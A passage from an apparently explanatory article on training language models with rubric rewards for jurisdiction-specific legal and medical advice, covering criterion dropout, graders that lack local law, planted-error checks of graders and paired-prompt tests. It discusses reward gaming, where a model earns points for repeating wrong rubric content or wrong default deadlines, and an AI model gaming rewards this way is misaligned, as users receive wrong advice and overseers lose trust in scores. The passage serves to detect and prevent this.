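Dropout would reduce the reward for a phrase such as "this assumes local law applies". It can't correct a wrong deadline in the rubric, because the model still earns points for repeating it whenever that criterion stays in. In a conditional answer, a wrong Texas deadline also goes unpenalized on any step that drops the Texas criterion. A second version groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which worked better in the experiments. But "California, 21 days", "Texas, 30 days" and "New York, 14 days" are so similar in wording that this version might drop all three at once. Yang, Guo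 and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but haven't tested this. A developer who uses dropout for legal advice should exempt the criterion for the user's own state.

### Graders that don't know the local rule

All four of these studies use a stronger language model to judge the weaker one, but the stronger model may also lack the correct Texas deadline. To a grader with that gap, "In Texas, 21 days" looks like a clear, specific and well-labelled answer, and using a panel of graders doesn't help if they all have the same gap.

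Graders may also struggle to give useful scores on national law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took a written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4o gave every model zero for the legal provisions it used. The paper attributes the zeros to the models' weakness in law, and they may have been deserved, but identical scores would be useless as a reward.

The grader needs the answer that applies to the user's context and the dated source text that supports it. For a Texas tenant's security deposit, the source is section 92.103 of the Texas Property Code as it stood when the tenant moved out, and the rule about a forwarding address. For a question asked today about the 2025 standard deduction, it is the law enacted in July 2025. If the developer has no source for a context, they should leave the response out of training.

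*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal agents in China, instructs its graders to judge strictly by the supplied answer and checklist. The graders also record a wrong article number separately from a wrong paragraph within the right article. With a similar distinction, a California answer that cites an outdated subdivision would be penalized less than one that cites the wrong statute. But a strict grader will still reject a correct answer if the supplied answer is based on the wrong state's law.

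Supplying the source doesn't guarantee that the grader uses it. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) has a useful test for this. Some answers contain a planted false value. Three graders see the question, the answer and the original passages, but aren't told what was changed. Each has to identify the wrong claim and the passage that contradicts it, which is hard for a grader that only guesses that something is wrong.

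The developer can also change the source, for example by editing the grader's copy of the Texas statute from 30 days to 45. The grader should then pass "45 days" and fail "30 days". If it still accepts 30, it is relying on what it learned in training, and will make the same mistake when the law really changes.

### Tests after training

The trained model should then answer pairs of prompts that differ in one fact.

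| Pair of prompts | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Flat in Austin, flat in San Diego | The deadline changes from 30 days to 21 |
| Flat in San Diego, flat in Los Angeles | The deadline stays at 21 days |
| Standard deduction for 2024, for 2025 | The amount changes from $14,600 to $15,750 |
| Lisinopril for a patient who is pregnant, who is not | The advice changes |
| Lisinopril for a patient who rents, who owns a home | The advice stays the same |

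The developer should count a pair as correct only if both answers are correct. A model that always says "21 days" gets half the individual prompts in the first row right but none of the pairs. Failures on the second and last rows mean that the model reacts to any change in the prompt, even an irrelevant one.

For pairs in different countries, the wording may also need to change. Curran and colleagues based their comparison of cities on functionalism, an approach from comparative law that matches rules by the problem they solve. A fair test would ask how a tenant gets her money back in each country, because a question about a landlord's deadline may not fit every legal system.

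Next, the developer tests states that were absent from training, such as Ohio. Training on Texas law can't teach the model Ohio's deadline, so the main check is whether the model still identifies its answer as Ohio law or says that it doesn't know. The developer should compare its answers with those it gave before training. If "21 days" has become more common in states where it is wrong, the model has learned to use California's deadline as a default.

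Finally, people who practise in the relevant places should read a sample of answers without seeing the rewards. A lawyer in Austin can review answers about deposits in Texas, and a doctor in Madrid can review blood pressure advice for patients there. Part of the sample should be random, to estimate how often the model is wrong, and part should come from the answers with the highest rewards, where gaming is most likely to show. If 5% of the Texas answers were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). Sixty correct answers in a random sample are fairly good evidence that the error rate in Texas is below 5%, but they aren't evidence about New York, which needs its own sample and reviewer. Any mistake the grader missed becomes a new altered answer for the next round of tests.
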